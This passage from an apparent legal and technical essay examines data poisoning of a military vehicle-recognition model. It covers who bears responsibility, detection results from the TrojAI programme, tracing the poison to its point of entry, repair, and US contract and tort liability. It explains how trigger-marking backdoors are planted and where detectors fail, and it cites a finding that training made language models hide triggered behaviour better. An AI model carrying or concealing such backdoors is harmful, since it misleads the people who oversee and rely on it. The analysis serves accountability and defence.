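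Blaming the adversary also doesn't release the government that fired from its own duties to civilians, because Article 51(8) of the Protocol keeps those duties in force even when the other side violates the law. Kwik compares poisoning to the use of human shields, where an attacker may not carry out a disproportionate strike and blame the excess deaths on the side that put the civilians there. A government whose system has been poisoned must keep monitoring it and intervene when something looks wrong, although Kwik would hold it responsible only for tampering it could have foreseen and identified.

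His description of responsibility as something that "transfers" from one side to the other is therefore misleading for a system with a human operator. The adversary has a duty to consider the people in the truck, in addition to the government's duty to verify its target, and both states can break the law in the same strike.

### A chosen trigger and general degradation

Suppose the adversary in the vehicle recogniser case pays a garage to paint the marking on civilian trucks, then waits for the government's drones to find them. On Kwik's view, this civilian false positive is an attack on civilians, and the officer who ordered it may be a war criminal even if everyone on the government's side acted honestly.

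The same 300 images could support a lawful operation if the marking were one that the government's army paints on its own supply trucks. The adversary may lawfully attack those trucks, so he may also cause the government to attack them. He would have to consider whether civilians use similar markings and how many civilians would be near the trucks when the missiles hit.

The adversary may object that a human operator stood between his images and the deaths. Kwik raises this difficulty himself in Articles of War when he discusses language models that advise operators. The harm then depends on an operator following bad advice, and Kwik asks how far the adversary could have foreseen that. In the vehicle recogniser case, the adversary could roughly estimate the risk. If the backdoor works on 80 per cent of marked trucks, and reviewers approve one in ten of the false labels, each marked truck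 that passes a camera has an 8 per cent chance of being struck. If he marks 50 trucks and the chances are independent, he should expect four strikes, and the probability of at least one is about 98 per cent, although human review makes it uncertain which trucks will be hit.

Now suppose he flips labels at random to make the recogniser worse at everything. He does not know whether the government will notice, where it will use the model or which vehicles the model will confuse. This is a random drop, and under Kwik's test it is probably not an attack unless the adversary knows something more specific, such as that the government is about to use the model in a crowded city. If it is not an attack, the main responsibility stays with the government, which seems fair because ordinary tests would probably reveal the damage.

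How much the adversary could foresee also depends on where he planted the images. On route (a), he leaves them on public websites and may not know who will collect them. They might end up training a civilian model, such as one that counts lorries for a toll company. On route (b), he tampers with footage he knows is military, but he may have to guess its purpose. On route (c), he corrupts field data during the war, and he may know which drones are watching which road and how soon the integrator will retrain the model. The case against him is strongest on route (c), if he meant to corrupt the model. If he only set out decoys to draw fire at the time, he used a lawful ruse, and the footage became poisoned data because the integrator later trained on it without checking the labels.

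## Whether poisoning can be detected and traced to its point of entry

How responsibility is divided among the government, the developer, the integrator and the adversary depends on whether anyone could have found the poison and whether investigators can trace where it entered. The developer was careless to miss the 300 false labels only if a reasonable check would have found them. The government's tests are a good defence only if better tests would also have missed the backdoor. If nobody could have found the poison, only the adversary is at fault. If someone could have, investigators still need to prove whether the images arrived with open data, government footage or retraining. Otherwise they can't say who had the chance to stop them, and each party can blame the others.

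Hindsight makes the search for a trigger look easier than it was. Investigators can see the marking when they examine the wreck after the strike, but beforehand nobody knows what the trigger looks like or whether there is one. A fair judgement of carelessness has to be based on how hard the search was before the strike.

### What each kind of detection requires

Filtering happens before training, and only a party with the training data can do it. A filter may compare pictures with their labels or, like AutoDetect, look for artificial patches. Hershkovitz (2026), in *Data Poisoning Primer*, a study for Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, judges that such tools struggle with poison designed to look valid. This applies more to clean-label poison than to the vehicle recogniser's false labels, which an attentive reviewer can see.

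A buyer that has the model but not its training data can try to reconstruct the trigger. A program adds a random patch to some clean pictures of trucks and calculates how changing each pixel would alter the model's output. It adjusts the patch to make the label "armoured vehicle" more likely, and repeats this until the patch changes the label on most of the pictures or the search fails. It may have to repeat the search for every other pair of classes. The search requires the model's weights, some clean pictures and a lot of computing time. It can also produce patches that change the labels a clean model gives. TopoTrigger, one of the methods that Reese and colleagues describe, reduces this problem by favouring patches with few separate pieces. It generates several candidates and passes them to a second model trained to distinguish poisoned models from clean ones.

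Analysing the weights is much faster, because the examiner does not have to run the model. A program computes statistics such as the average and the extremes of the weights, and compares them with those of models known to be clean or poisoned. Some backdoors leave a simple trace. If a trigger turns every kind of picture into one class, the model has to assign a much wider range of features to that class than to the others, and the class's weights in the final layer add up to an unusually large sum. The vehicle recogniser's backdoor affects only trucks, so its trace would probably be fainter. Most of these methods also need a collection of comparable models, which the buyer of a specialised military recogniser may not have, and they give only a probability that a backdoor exists, whereas reconstruction can produce the trigger itself.

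An examiner can also record a model's internal activity while it processes an input. Reese and colleagues report an experiment in which simple classifiers trained on such recordings recognised active backdoors in language models almost perfectly in most cases. But the classifiers had learned from examples containing the trigger, so the method is better at confirming a suspected trigger than at finding an unknown one. Another technique, which did not learn from labelled examples of the trigger, found no feature that clearly belonged to the backdoor.

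Monitoring a model in use requires no access to its training data and sometimes none to its weights. An early method called STRIP lays other pictures over the one it is checking. This changes a clean model's answer, but a strong trigger keeps a poisoned model's answer the same. A later monitor compares the model's internal activity on each new picture with its activity on reference pictures. With 300 references, it correctly accepted or rejected 90 per cent of the pictures in a test on street-sign classifiers. If one vehicle in 10,000 carried a trigger marking, and the monitor was equally accurate on marked and unmarked vehicles, it would raise about 1,100 false alarms for each marked vehicle it caught. An army could use such a monitor to request a second look, but not to cancel strikes automatically.

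### The TrojAI tests

Much of the best evidence on detection comes from TrojAI, a programme started in 2020 by the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), a US intelligence research agency. Its scenario resembles the purchase of a recogniser, in which a buyer receives a finished model from an outside supplier and has to decide whether to trust it without controlling the training data. The programme mostly did not cover filtering that data.

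The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and its partners trained 19,264 models for the tests and put backdoors in about half of them. In each round, research teams practised on labelled models and then submitted a detection program. NIST ran these programs on hidden models in isolated virtual machines without internet access, so the teams could not inspect the models by hand. Later rounds provided fewer practice models, sometimes only one clean and one poisoned.

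Reese and colleagues mostly report results as AUROC, the metric the TNO team used for AutoDetect. Here it measures how reliably a detector ranks poisoned models above clean ones, and a score of 0.5 is again no better than guessing. The table shows the best result for trigger reconstruction and, where available, for one weight-analysis method, which its developers tried in seven configurations.

| Models | Hidden test models per round | Trigger reconstruction | Weight analysis |
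|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifiers, four rounds, 2020–21 | 100–288 | 0.91–0.93 | – |
| Street-sign classifiers, 2022 | 216 | 0.86 | 0.99 |
| Object detectors, 2022 | 144 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Object detectors, 2023 | 185 | 0.93 | 0.56 |
| Smaller language models, five rounds, 2021–22 | 360–504 | 0.92–0.95 | – |
| Network-traffic classifiers, February 2024 | 48 | 0.71 | – |
| Large language models, 2024 | 12 | 1.00 | – |

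These are good results for a problem that had hardly any literature when the programme began, but they are not detection rates. A score of 0.92 could come from a detector that catches 84 per cent of poisoned models and wrongly flags 16 per cent of clean ones. If one in 100 models offered to an armed force had a backdoor, about 19 of every 20 alarms from that detector would be false. An alarm would justify examining the model more closely but be weak evidence that the supplier had delivered a poisoned model.

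The perfect score for large language models comes from tests on only 12 models. If six of them had backdoors, a detector that misses one poisoned model in ten would still have a 53 per cent chance of catching all six. The triggers were fixed sequences of words, and every backdoor worked more than 95 per cent of the time. Reese and colleagues still describe large language models as a "security crisis", because the possible triggers are practically endless and can include abstract ideas or the course of a conversation.

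Object detectors are the closest match to a system that finds vehicles in drone footage. Weight analysis worked very well on them in 2022 but did little better than guessing in 2023, so success on one set of object detectors doesn't guarantee success on the next.

### Where the detectors failed

Many detectors learned quirks of the particular models they were trained on. In the early image rounds, one team's detectors did well on models from their own round but poorly on those from the rounds before and after. Another team's detectors carried over better with each round. But Reese and colleagues found many detectors extremely sensitive to details such as the learning rate and the length of training. A secret recogniser, whose training methods only the developer knows, could easily fall outside what a detector has learned to handle.

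In some tests, detectors built for reliable backdoors performed worse on models whose backdoors worked less often. The drop was usually slight for models that answer questions about a text. For large language models, four detectors that had been perfect gave very uneven results, and in the worst case one did no better than guessing. An adversary with many chances to display the trigger may accept a backdoor that works one time in five.

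Ordinary model errors kept causing false alarms. A model that keeps confusing two classes may have a backdoor or may just be badly trained, and clean models also learn accidental shortcuts, known as natural trojans. NIST therefore tried to use only highly accurate models. Armed forces don't always have models that accurate. Maven reportedly identifies objects correctly only about 60 per cent of the time, and detectors would probably raise more false alarms on such a system.

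Spare capacity also helps to hide a backdoor. In a large network that performs a simple task, such as a big commercial network adapted to distinguish a few kinds of vehicle, the backdoor can spread through weights that hardly affect anything else. When a task uses most of a network's capacity, poisoning has to disturb weights that the task depends on, which makes it easier to notice.

An expert witness might reconstruct a trigger correctly and still fail to convince a judge, to whom it could look like coloured noise. In a 2024 competition, researchers reconstructed known triggers from one image classifier, and 100 people tried to identify each result from eight options, where guessing would be right 12.5 per cent of the time. For reconstructions made with a method called FEUD, 92 per cent recognised a clownfish and 82 per cent a smiley face, but only 17 per cent recognised a strawberry and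 5 per cent an elephant-skin texture.

Combining detectors from several teams worked better than combining detectors from a single team. A buyer could reasonably commission two independent scans of different kinds, but would then have to decide what to do if their results conflicted.

### A proof that effective poisoning is detectable

In *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks*, Esfandiari, MacPhee and colleagues (2025) prove that if an attack on a labelled dataset works, a statistical test can detect it. In their example, an adversary adds a small magenta square to some training pictures and labels them "airliner", so that the model later mistakes a military jet with the square for a civilian plane. They argue that poison which produces the intended effect can't be statistically independent of the clean data, and that this dependence is measurable. Their test runs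 in polynomial time, meaning that computing time grows at a manageable rate with the size of the problem, while an earlier method with a guarantee could need exponentially more time. The proof also holds against an adversary with unlimited computing power.

The guarantee assumes that the source was clean at some point and that the clean examples are exchangeable, meaning that any order of them is equally likely. A web collection on route (a) may have contained poison from the day the developer assembled it, which would leave no clean starting point. On route (b), the government might have an older archive that it trusts. On route (c), the developer's original training set could serve, if the integrator can get it. But field data changes with the season, the terrain and the enemy's equipment, so the frames are not exchangeable, and the test might flag an ordinary change such as the first snowfall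 as poisoning.

The proof guarantees only that the test will do better than guessing, which may be far from good enough to accuse anyone. In practice the test did much better than guaranteed. On a standard set of German traffic signs, its false negative rate was 1.2 per cent higher than that of the best existing method, and its false positive rate was 0.4 per cent lower. On a set of small everyday pictures, both rates were slightly lower.

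When only a small share of the training data is poisoned, a detection method can be "better than guessing" by very little. A team from Indiana University Bloomington, whose work Reese and colleagues include, relates a backdoor's detectability to the total variation distance between the clean task and the poisoned one. This distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never overlap. In the vehicle recogniser case, no clean truck has the marking, so the distance equals the poisoned share, 0.003. Given one labelled picture drawn at random from either the clean or the poisoned dataset, the best possible method would identify the right dataset 50.15 per cent of the time.

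But a developer can examine more than one picture. A sample of 1,000 has a 95 per cent chance of containing at least one of the poisoned images, and the developer holds all 100,000. Detection then depends on whether a poisoned picture looks different from a clean one when someone examines it. A small dose can also produce a strong backdoor, since a model can learn a rare marking thoroughly. When researchers tested how well internal activity revealed backdoors in language models, the results were almost the same whether they had poisoned 1 or 2 per cent of the fine-tuning data. They did not test smaller doses. Still, a fixed limit such as 1 per cent is a poor guide to when detection becomes hopeless, because that depends on the detection method and on how the adversary made the poison.

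### From the wreck back to the data

Suppose photographs show that two burnt trucks carried the same marking. Investigators can take 50 pictures of ordinary trucks, add the marking to copies of them and run both sets through the image-recognition model. If the model classifies one of the unmarked trucks and 40 of the marked ones as armoured, the marking is almost certainly causing the error. Anyone who can run the model can do this test, even without access to its weights. But the test does not prove poisoning, because the model could have learned to associate the marking with armoured vehicles from pictures that nobody had tampered with.

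The training data can help to settle that. Once the developer knows the marking, it can search its 100,000 pictures for it. If it finds 300 marked trucks, all labelled "armoured vehicle", while annotators mislabelled only 1 per cent of the other trucks, random error is not a plausible explanation. The annotators might still have honestly misunderstood, because the labelling instructions could have told them that the marking belonged to an armoured unit. Investigators would therefore need to see the instructions as well as the pictures, and preferably speak to the annotators.

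To establish how the 300 images got in, they would need records that someone had to start keeping long before the strike.

| Evidence | Route (a), open data | Route (b), government footage | Route (c), retraining | Who usually holds it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saved versions of the model | The delivered version already fails | The delivered version already fails | The delivered version works and a later one fails | Developer and integrator |
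| Signed files | Rarely available for web pictures | Can show whether the false labels were present at handover | Can show which account approved each label | Government, developer and integrator |
| Provenance records | Web address and download date | Archive, and who edited the file | Flight, batch and labeller | Whoever collected or changed the data |
| Retraining without one source | Fault disappears without the web pictures | Fault disappears without the footage | Fault disappears without the field frames | Whoever holds the full training set |

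Saved versions are the easiest of these to use. If the model that the developer delivered classifies marked trucks correctly, the fault appeared later, and the retraining becomes the main suspect. If the delivered model already fails, the integrator's updates did not introduce the fault. With a copy of each weekly version, investigators can also find the first one that fails. The poisoning had begun by then, but it may have begun weeks earlier. If the adversary planted 25 frames a week, the model might have needed five or six batches to learn the marking, so the last batch before the first failure may contain no more poison than the ones before it.

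Digital signatures work best at a handover. When the government supplies footage, it can calculate a fingerprint of every file, including the label files, and sign the list. If poisoned labels match the list, they were already there at delivery; otherwise, someone changed them afterwards. But a signature proves only that a particular key signed a particular file, not that the label was true or that the key's owner was the person using it. If an adversary steals an annotator's login and changes labels, the records will attribute those changes to the annotator.

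Provenance records can also stop too early. Esfandiari and colleagues point out that some models obtain training data by querying other models, and that this can pass poison along. If the vehicle recogniser learned from labels that an older model had produced, the record would name the older model, and investigators would then have to trace that model's training data. On route (a), even a complete record ends at a web address, so it could show that the developer collected the picture in March but not who had put it there.

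Retraining without a suspect source can test whether that source caused the fault, which records can't show. Training involves chance, so a single comparison is not enough. Suppose the developer trains ten models on all the data and ten more without the government footage. If all of the first ten have the backdoor and none of the second ten do, the probability of that split occurring by chance is about one in 185,000. The developer should also train some models without an equally large group of other pictures, in case removing that much data of any kind weakens the backdoor.

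This experiment can still mislead when the poison came from more than one place. If 150 images are enough to plant the backdoor, and the adversary put 150 on a website and 150 in the government footage, removing either group leaves the fault in place, so an investigator might wrongly clear both sources. The investigator could correct that mistake by adding each source separately to clean data and checking whether the fault appears, but this requires more training runs. For a small recogniser, the extra runs should be manageable. For a large language model, training even one new version from scratch may be infeasible, and investigators would have to experiment on a smaller model or on the fine-tuning stage alone.

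None of this evidence alone identifies the adversary. It can show that the false labels came through one annotator's account on one afternoon, which is enough reason to ask why the company did not check that account's work. Police or intelligence services would have to establish whether the annotator acted for money, acted for a foreign state or had no part in it.

### How secrecy and trade secrets obstruct an inquiry

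The parties under suspicion hold the records needed to trace the poisoning, and each has a legitimate reason not to share them. The government may classify its footage because it reveals what its drones can see. The developer may regard its weights, list of sources and filtering rules as trade secrets. The integrator may have promised both confidentiality. If a British developer had trained on Ukrainian frames, the Ukrainian government would hold those frames.

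Limited access also restricts what an expert can find. If the developer allows outsiders only to send pictures and receive labels, they can test a known marking, but they can't analyse the weights, and the usual methods of reconstructing a trigger won't work. If the government withholds the footage, nobody else can distinguish a false label from a natural shortcut. Investigators might then establish that the model has a backdoor without learning whose data created it.

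Publishing the findings while a poisoned model is still in service is dangerous, because anyone who learns the trigger can use it. A government would be right to keep the trigger secret until it had withdrawn the model, but the victims' lawyers could not check its explanation in the meantime. Officials who had ignored a warning could also cite the safety of their troops as a reason for secrecy.

The TrojAI tests suggest a partial solution. NIST ran the research teams' detection programs on the hidden models, using isolated machines, and released results and logs, so the teams never received the models. An independent examiner could test a secret recogniser or search secret footage in a similar way. The parties could also deposit a fingerprint of their complete data list with a third party at delivery. The fingerprint would reveal nothing about the pictures, but the list would no longer match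 it if someone later deleted an embarrassing entry. The parties would have to agree to both arrangements before anything goes wrong, because afterwards at least one of them will probably have a reason to refuse. An examiner working through sealed software also can't follow up an odd result as freely as someone who can look at the pictures.

### Why repair is unreliable

Once investigators have found a backdoor, the simplest remedy is to delete the poisoned pictures and train a new model, but that can be expensive, and the customer may not have the training data. The alternative is to repair the existing model's weights. Reese and colleagues conclude that how to remove a backdoor completely without damaging the model remains unsolved.

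TrojAI measured repairs with a score called fidelity. For a poisoned model, fidelity is the proportion of the backdoor's success that the repair removes, multiplied by the proportion of normal performance that the model keeps. Suppose a backdoor makes a model classify marked trucks as armoured vehicles, and a repair cuts the backdoor's success rate from 80 to 20 per cent but lowers the model's ordinary accuracy from 90 to 81 per cent. The repair has removed 75 per cent of the backdoor's success and kept 90 per cent of the model's accuracy, so fidelity is 0.75 × 0.9, or about 0.68.

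Pruning, which removes some of a model's weights, worked poorly on image classifiers. In poisoned models, the backdoors still worked 24 per cent of the time after pruning, and accuracy on clean pictures was only 71 per cent. In models without backdoors, accuracy after pruning was 51 per cent, so pruning a model as a precaution can ruin a sound one. Another method, which corrected the model's internal activity as each picture came in and left the weights unchanged, reduced the backdoors' success rate to 7 per cent and kept accuracy at 96 per cent. But its developers had trained it on 288 street-sign classifiers, half of them poisoned, and few armies have a comparable collection of poisoned vehicle recognisers.

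Results for large language models were much worse. On a leaderboard from late 2024, the best entry scored 0.52 for fidelity, and the backdoors still worked about 66 per cent of the time after the repair. The example program that NIST gave the teams as a template scored 0.45. Reese and colleagues also cite an experiment in which training meant to remove hidden behaviour sometimes made language models recognise their triggers more precisely, which hid the behaviour better.

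Knowing the trigger makes a backdoor easier to remove. The developer of the vehicle recogniser could fine-tune it on many correctly labelled pictures of marked trucks, which contradict the false rule, and then test whether the marking still has any effect. The test should include faded, dirty and half-hidden versions of the marking, which would make it harder to pass. But it would not detect a second backdoor with a different trigger, and an adversary who managed to plant one may well have planted two. Hershkovitz describes pruning, deliberate "unlearning" and forensic attribution as immature and costly.

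A repair can also destroy evidence. If the integrator fine-tunes the only copy of the model to get it back into service, nobody can later measure how the original treated marked trucks. Fixing the fault quickly may be the responsible thing to do for the troops, but it can also erase the best proof of the integrator's own mistake. The integrator should first save the faulty version, the data and the logs, which takes little time.

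### What a careful party could find today

By 2026 no supplier of military AI could plausibly say that poisoning was unforeseeable. That January, after a public programme lasting several years, Reese and colleagues published their final report, which advises organisations to test models for backdoors before using them in critical systems. A supplier that foresees the general danger may still be unable to find a particular marking, because what a party can find depends mainly on what it can see.

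A developer with 100,000 labelled pictures should usually find crude poison such as the vehicle recogniser's false labels, but even a careful developer might miss clean-label poison. Esfandiari and colleagues suspect that an engineer checking a large and varied image collection by hand would probably also miss a small patch, though they know of no study that has tested this.

A government that receives the weights can be expected to have someone scan them for backdoors. If one model in 100 has a backdoor, and a detector catches 84 per cent of poisoned models while wrongly flagging 16 per cent of clean ones, a clean result lowers the risk to about one in 520. That makes the scan worth doing, but it would be careless to treat a clean result as proof that the model has no backdoor. A government that accepts a model without its weights can't be blamed for failing to analyse them, but it can be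 asked why it bought a targeting system it couldn't inspect.

An integrator that retrains the model has the best chance of catching a change, because it has the version from before retraining. TrojAI's researchers found weight analysis significantly easier when they could compare a fine-tuned model with its clean original, since any backdoor would have to be in the differences between the two. An integrator that kept no earlier version would be hard to excuse, because storing one is cheap and there may be no other copy.

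A party using the recogniser is expected to do much more after the first suspicious strike. Photographs of the wreck show the marking, and a test with marked and unmarked copies of the same pictures could take less than a day. If the party still had the model, the data and the earlier versions, it should then be able to say whether the marking causes the error and roughly when the error began. If it kept using the recogniser without running that test, it could no longer defend itself by saying the backdoor had been hard to find.

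## Whether contracts and courts would make anyone pay

A developer can defend itself against a negligence claim by showing that a backdoor was hard to find, but the same fact can hurt it in a contract dispute. Once the US government has accepted a product, the government's best claim is usually that no reasonable inspection would have found the fault. A developer facing both claims might therefore argue in the negligence case that nobody could have found the backdoor, and in the contract case that any competent buyer would have found it.

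### What the government gives up by accepting a model

An authorised official accepts goods by taking ownership of them for the government. *Inspection of Supplies-Fixed-Price* (1996) sets the standard terms for large fixed-price purchases and is a clause in the Federal Acquisition Regulation, which governs most federal buying. It makes acceptance "conclusive", so the government normally can't complain about a fault afterwards. The exceptions are latent defects, fraud, gross mistakes amounting to fraud, and anything else the contract provides for. A latent defect is a fault that existed at delivery but that reasonable inspection would not have found. The government can make the contractor correct or replace a product with such a defect at no extra charge, or repay a fair part of the price.

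The 1996 wording is still in use. The Pentagon has made purchases under an overhauled version of the Regulation since 1 February 2026, according to *DFARS Overhaul Class Deviations*. The Department of Energy's *Part 46* (2025), which sets out the overhauled text on quality, still includes the clause, with its old date.

On route (a) in the vehicle recogniser case, the backdoor looks like a latent defect, because it was in the model at delivery and a test without marked trucks would not have exposed it. The contractor's best reply is that a reasonable buyer would have scanned the weights. If experts agreed that a scan would have caught such a backdoor 84 per cent of the time, a judge deciding what was more likely than not could find that the defect was not latent. The government would then lose its claim because it skipped a test the contract did not require. In response, the government's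 lawyers would point to the uneven record of scans on object detectors.

The government must also show that the model was defective or failed to meet the contract. If the contract required only 95 per cent accuracy on a test set, the poisoned model may have met it. A better contract would cover the training process. The Department of Energy text defines complex items as having qualities "not wholly visible in the end item", which someone has to check during production. A neural network fits that definition well. The text requires higher quality standards for complex or critical items, so a contract could require the developer to check a sample of labels from every source before training. But for commercial products, the government must rely on the seller's own quality checks before delivery unless buyers in that market customarily inspect during production.

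### Commercial terms

AI companies often sell ready-made models under the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Contract Terms and Conditions—Commercial Products and Commercial Services* (2023), in which the seller warrants that the product is fit for the particular purpose described in the contract. A recogniser that mistakes marked trucks for armour arguably breaches this warranty. But a software licence attached to the contract takes precedence over both the warranty and the technical specification, so a disclaimer in the licence could defeat a claim for the breach.

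The seller also owes the government no consequential damages (losses caused by the fault, beyond the cost of the product itself) for defects in accepted goods, unless an express warranty provides otherwise. A government that paid $2 million for the recogniser might get a replacement or its money back, but not the cost of withdrawing the model from every unit or the money it paid to the family. An express warranty about the training data could change that, though the developer would probably charge for it.

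The government has to claim within a reasonable time after it found the defect or should have found it. It must also do so before the product's condition changes substantially, unless the defect caused the change. The second deadline can be hard to meet when the integrator retrains the model every week. The model may have gone through 50 updates by the time someone notices the marking, and the developer can argue that the government no longer has the product it bought. An untouched copy of the delivered version would weaken that argument.

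A developer might argue that the poisoning was an act of "the public enemy", which commercial contract terms list among the events that excuse non-performance. The excuse appears in a paragraph on delays, so it fits late delivery better than faulty delivery. The developer would also have to show that it was not at fault, which would be hard if it had never checked samples from its data sources.

Under ordinary supply contracts, the government generally bears the loss if a defective product destroys other government property, such as a drone. The Department of Energy text excludes commercial products and information technology from this policy. The exclusion may make little difference for a recogniser sold commercially, because the bar on consequential damages would probably protect its seller anyway.

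None of these clauses applies automatically to "other transaction" agreements, which are flexible contracts that the Pentagon often uses for prototypes. It used one for a 2025 deal with OpenAI worth up to $200 million. The parties to these agreements negotiate who pays for a hidden defect, and they rarely publish the terms.

### Footage that the government supplied

On route (b), the contractor may be the one with a claim. In *United States v. Spearin* (1918), the Supreme Court held that a builder who must follow the government's plans is not responsible for defects in them. Courts have applied similar reasoning to materials the government supplies. A standard clause on government property also lets a contractor ask for repairs, replacements and a price adjustment if the property is unsuitable. But that clause covers tangible property and excludes software and intellectual property, so it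 applies more clearly to a hard drive than to the footage stored on it. Without a contract term about data, the contractor would probably have to rely on the principle from *Spearin*.

That principle doesn't protect a contractor that ignored an obvious fault. A developer whose staff saw dozens of trucks labelled "armoured vehicle" in the footage should have asked about them. If officials knew that someone had tampered with the archive but didn't tell the developer, the developer could also argue that the government breached the contract by withholding vital information that the developer had no way of getting.

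Secrecy can block this argument. In 1991 the Navy cancelled a contract with General Dynamics and McDonnell Douglas for the A-12 stealth aircraft, blaming the companies for failing to perform. They replied that the government had withheld what it knew about stealth technology. The Supreme Court ruled in *General Dynamics v. United States* (2011) that state secrets prevented courts from judging that defence, and left each side with the money it held when the suit began. If the poisoned footage is secret, whoever holds the disputed money when the case starts may likewise keep it.

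### False statements and indemnities

The False Claims Act penalises contractors that knowingly make false claims for payment. "Knowingly" covers reckless disregard for the truth and deliberate ignorance of it, so the government need not prove an intent to defraud. A liable contractor owes three times the government's loss plus a penalty for each claim. Insiders can sue on the government's behalf and usually receive 15 to 30 per cent of the proceeds.

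A developer does not make a false claim merely by unknowingly delivering a model trained on data that an adversary poisoned. But it could be liable for lying to the government about its precautions. If it certified that its staff had sampled every source when nobody had, it could be liable even before anyone found a backdoor. The lie must also be material to the government's decision to pay. Under *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016), if officials paid despite knowing the truth, that is strong evidence that the lie was not material.

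Under *Escobar*, some misleading half-truths also count as misrepresentations. A developer would therefore risk liability if it certified that it knew of no compromised data but didn't mention that it had never checked.

Cybersecurity cases suggest how this could work. In March 2025 the Justice Department announced that MORSECORP, a Massachusetts defence contractor, would pay $4.6 million to settle allegations under the Act. The company had reported a score of 104 for its security controls, out of a maximum of 110. A consultant later calculated a score of minus 142, and the company took almost a year to correct its report. A false report about data screening could lead to a similar case, but the money would go to the treasury and any whistleblower, not to the family.

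The government can also promise to cover a contractor's own liability. The Federal Acquisition Regulation makes an indemnity clause in a software licence unenforceable if it would commit money that Congress has not provided, unless a statute authorises the indemnity. The best-known such statute is Public Law 85-804 of 1958, which lets the Pentagon cover claims for death, injury and property damage that exceed the contractor's insurance. The contract must define the risk as unusually hazardous or nuclear, and the protection excludes wilful misconduct or bad faith by the company's senior managers.

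A developer would have to persuade the Pentagon beforehand to include poisoned data in that definition. Even then, the indemnity would not give the family a right to sue, though it would make a successful claimant more likely to be paid.

### Suing the government

Nobody can sue the United States without its consent. The Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946 gives that consent for many careless acts by federal employees, but not for claims over combatant activities in wartime, officials' policy choices or injuries suffered abroad. In *Sosa v. Alvarez-Machain* (2004), the Supreme Court applied the exclusion for foreign injuries even where the decisions behind them were made in the United States. So the family in the vehicle recogniser case would gain nothing by showing that an office in Virginia had approved the model without asking about its data.

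Courts are also reluctant to review a decision to strike. In 1998 US missiles destroyed a Sudanese pharmaceutical factory that the US government linked to chemical weapons and Osama bin Laden. The owners denied this and sued. In 2010 a federal appeals court in Washington dismissed their remaining claims because it considered the justification for the attack a political question. The adversary's state would usually be immune in American courts, with exceptions such as one for American victims of designated state sponsors of terrorism.

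American soldiers would have little more success suing their own government. Suppose the adversary had chosen a marking found on the army's own supply trucks, and a strike injured the drivers. *Feres v. United States* (1950) bars service members from suing the government over injuries incident to their service, although they can receive military benefits. According to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. troops may sue military contractors for their injuries, Supreme Court rules* (2026), Justice Clarence Thomas has objected to such precedents, which also block claims over military medical care, and did not want the rule extended to contractors.

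A contractor that compensates soldiers generally cannot recover the money from the government through a tort claim. The Supreme Court decided this in *Stencel Aero Engineering v. United States* (1977), a case about an aircraft escape system. If the harm began with the government's own footage, a developer might therefore have to pay for it and be able to seek reimbursement only under its contract.

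### The contractor defence after Hencely

Contractors do not automatically share the government's immunity, but they have a defence that comes from *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988). A Marine helicopter crashed during training, and the pilot drowned. His father sued the manufacturer, arguing that the escape hatch should have opened inwards. The government's contract required it to open outwards. The Supreme Court held that state law could not make a supplier liable for such a design if the supplier met three conditions:

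- The government approved reasonably precise specifications.
- The equipment conformed to those specifications.
- The supplier warned the government about dangers that the supplier knew of and the government did not.

Some appeals courts later went much further, dismissing claims against contractors that had worked under military command in combat operations, even when the contractor had allegedly disobeyed the military's instructions. The U.S. Supreme Court ended that approach in April 2026, ruling six to three in *Hencely v. Fluor Corp*.

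In 2016 Ahmad Nayeb, a Taliban operative working for a Fluor subcontractor at Bagram Airfield in Afghanistan, blew himself up on the base. He killed five people and wounded 17, including Winston Hencely, a 20-year-old soldier who had tried to question him. The Army had approved Nayeb's employment despite knowing of his past involvement with the Taliban, but base rules required Fluor to keep him in constant view whenever he was away from his work site. Army investigators found that Fluor had lost track of him for nearly an hour on the day of the attack and had earlier let him take tools that he used to build the bomb.

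Fluor, with the federal government's support, argued that Hencely could not sue over these events. The U.S. Supreme Court disagreed, because the military had neither ordered nor authorised the conduct he complained about. The exception for combatant activities protects the government and does not itself apply to contractors. Even if the federal interest in combat can displace state law, it does so only when a suit challenges conduct or decisions that were the military's own.

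The facts resemble those of a data poisoning case, since a hostile agent exploited a contractor's alleged carelessness and the military had knowingly accepted part of the risk. A developer can no longer have a suit dismissed merely because the harm happened in combat. If the family claims that the strike itself was reckless, it is challenging a military decision and will probably lose. If it claims instead that the developer never checked its labels, the developer would have to show that the government ordered or authorised that neglect.

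In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes mistook an Iranian airliner for a warplane and shot it down, killing 290 people. Relatives sued the government and companies that had worked on the ship's Aegis air defence system. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992) a federal appeals court dismissed both sets of claims because of the exception for combatant activities. *Hencely* undermines the reasoning that protected the companies, although their lawyers could still argue that the decision to fire belonged to the military.

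Hencely has not yet won any money, since the Court only sent his case back. According to National Law Review's *Supreme Court Refuses to Extend ‘Battlefield Preemption’ Defense*, Fluor may now argue that the government openly or tacitly approved parts of its conduct. A developer could make the same argument about poisoned footage that a ministry had reviewed.

Congress could restore a wider defence, as the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Says Negligence Suits Against Military Contractor* (2026) points out. Congress has already shielded contractors that carry out atomic weapons tests. Bloomberg Law's *Battlefield Contractors Confront Risks After High Court Ruling* (2026) predicts that contractors will rethink their pricing. If they raise their prices, taxpayers would bear part of the cost of such suits even though the government keeps its immunity.

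A foreign family would face further obstacles. One route into American courts was the Alien Tort Statute, which let foreigners sue over certain violations of international law. Dodge (2026) explains in *Supreme Court Closes the Door on the Alien Tort Statute* that the Court's June 2026 decision in *Cisco Systems v. Doe* ended a range of human rights cases. The family would have to bring an ordinary negligence claim under state law or the law of the country where the strike took place. The *Hencely* majority saw little difficulty in applying foreign law, but Justice Samuel Alito, in dissent, called it a daunting task.

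Alito also feared that contractors would blame the military and demand sensitive documents and testimony from commanders. A developer accused of causing a mistaken strike would want to know how long the operator had looked at the truck. If the government refused to reveal this, a judge might end the case. In 1987 two Iraqi missiles struck the USS Stark and killed 37 sailors. The family of one sailor sued the companies behind the ship's missile defences, but a federal appeals court dismissed the claim in 1991 because state secrets made a trial impossible.

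### Whether a poisoned model met its specifications

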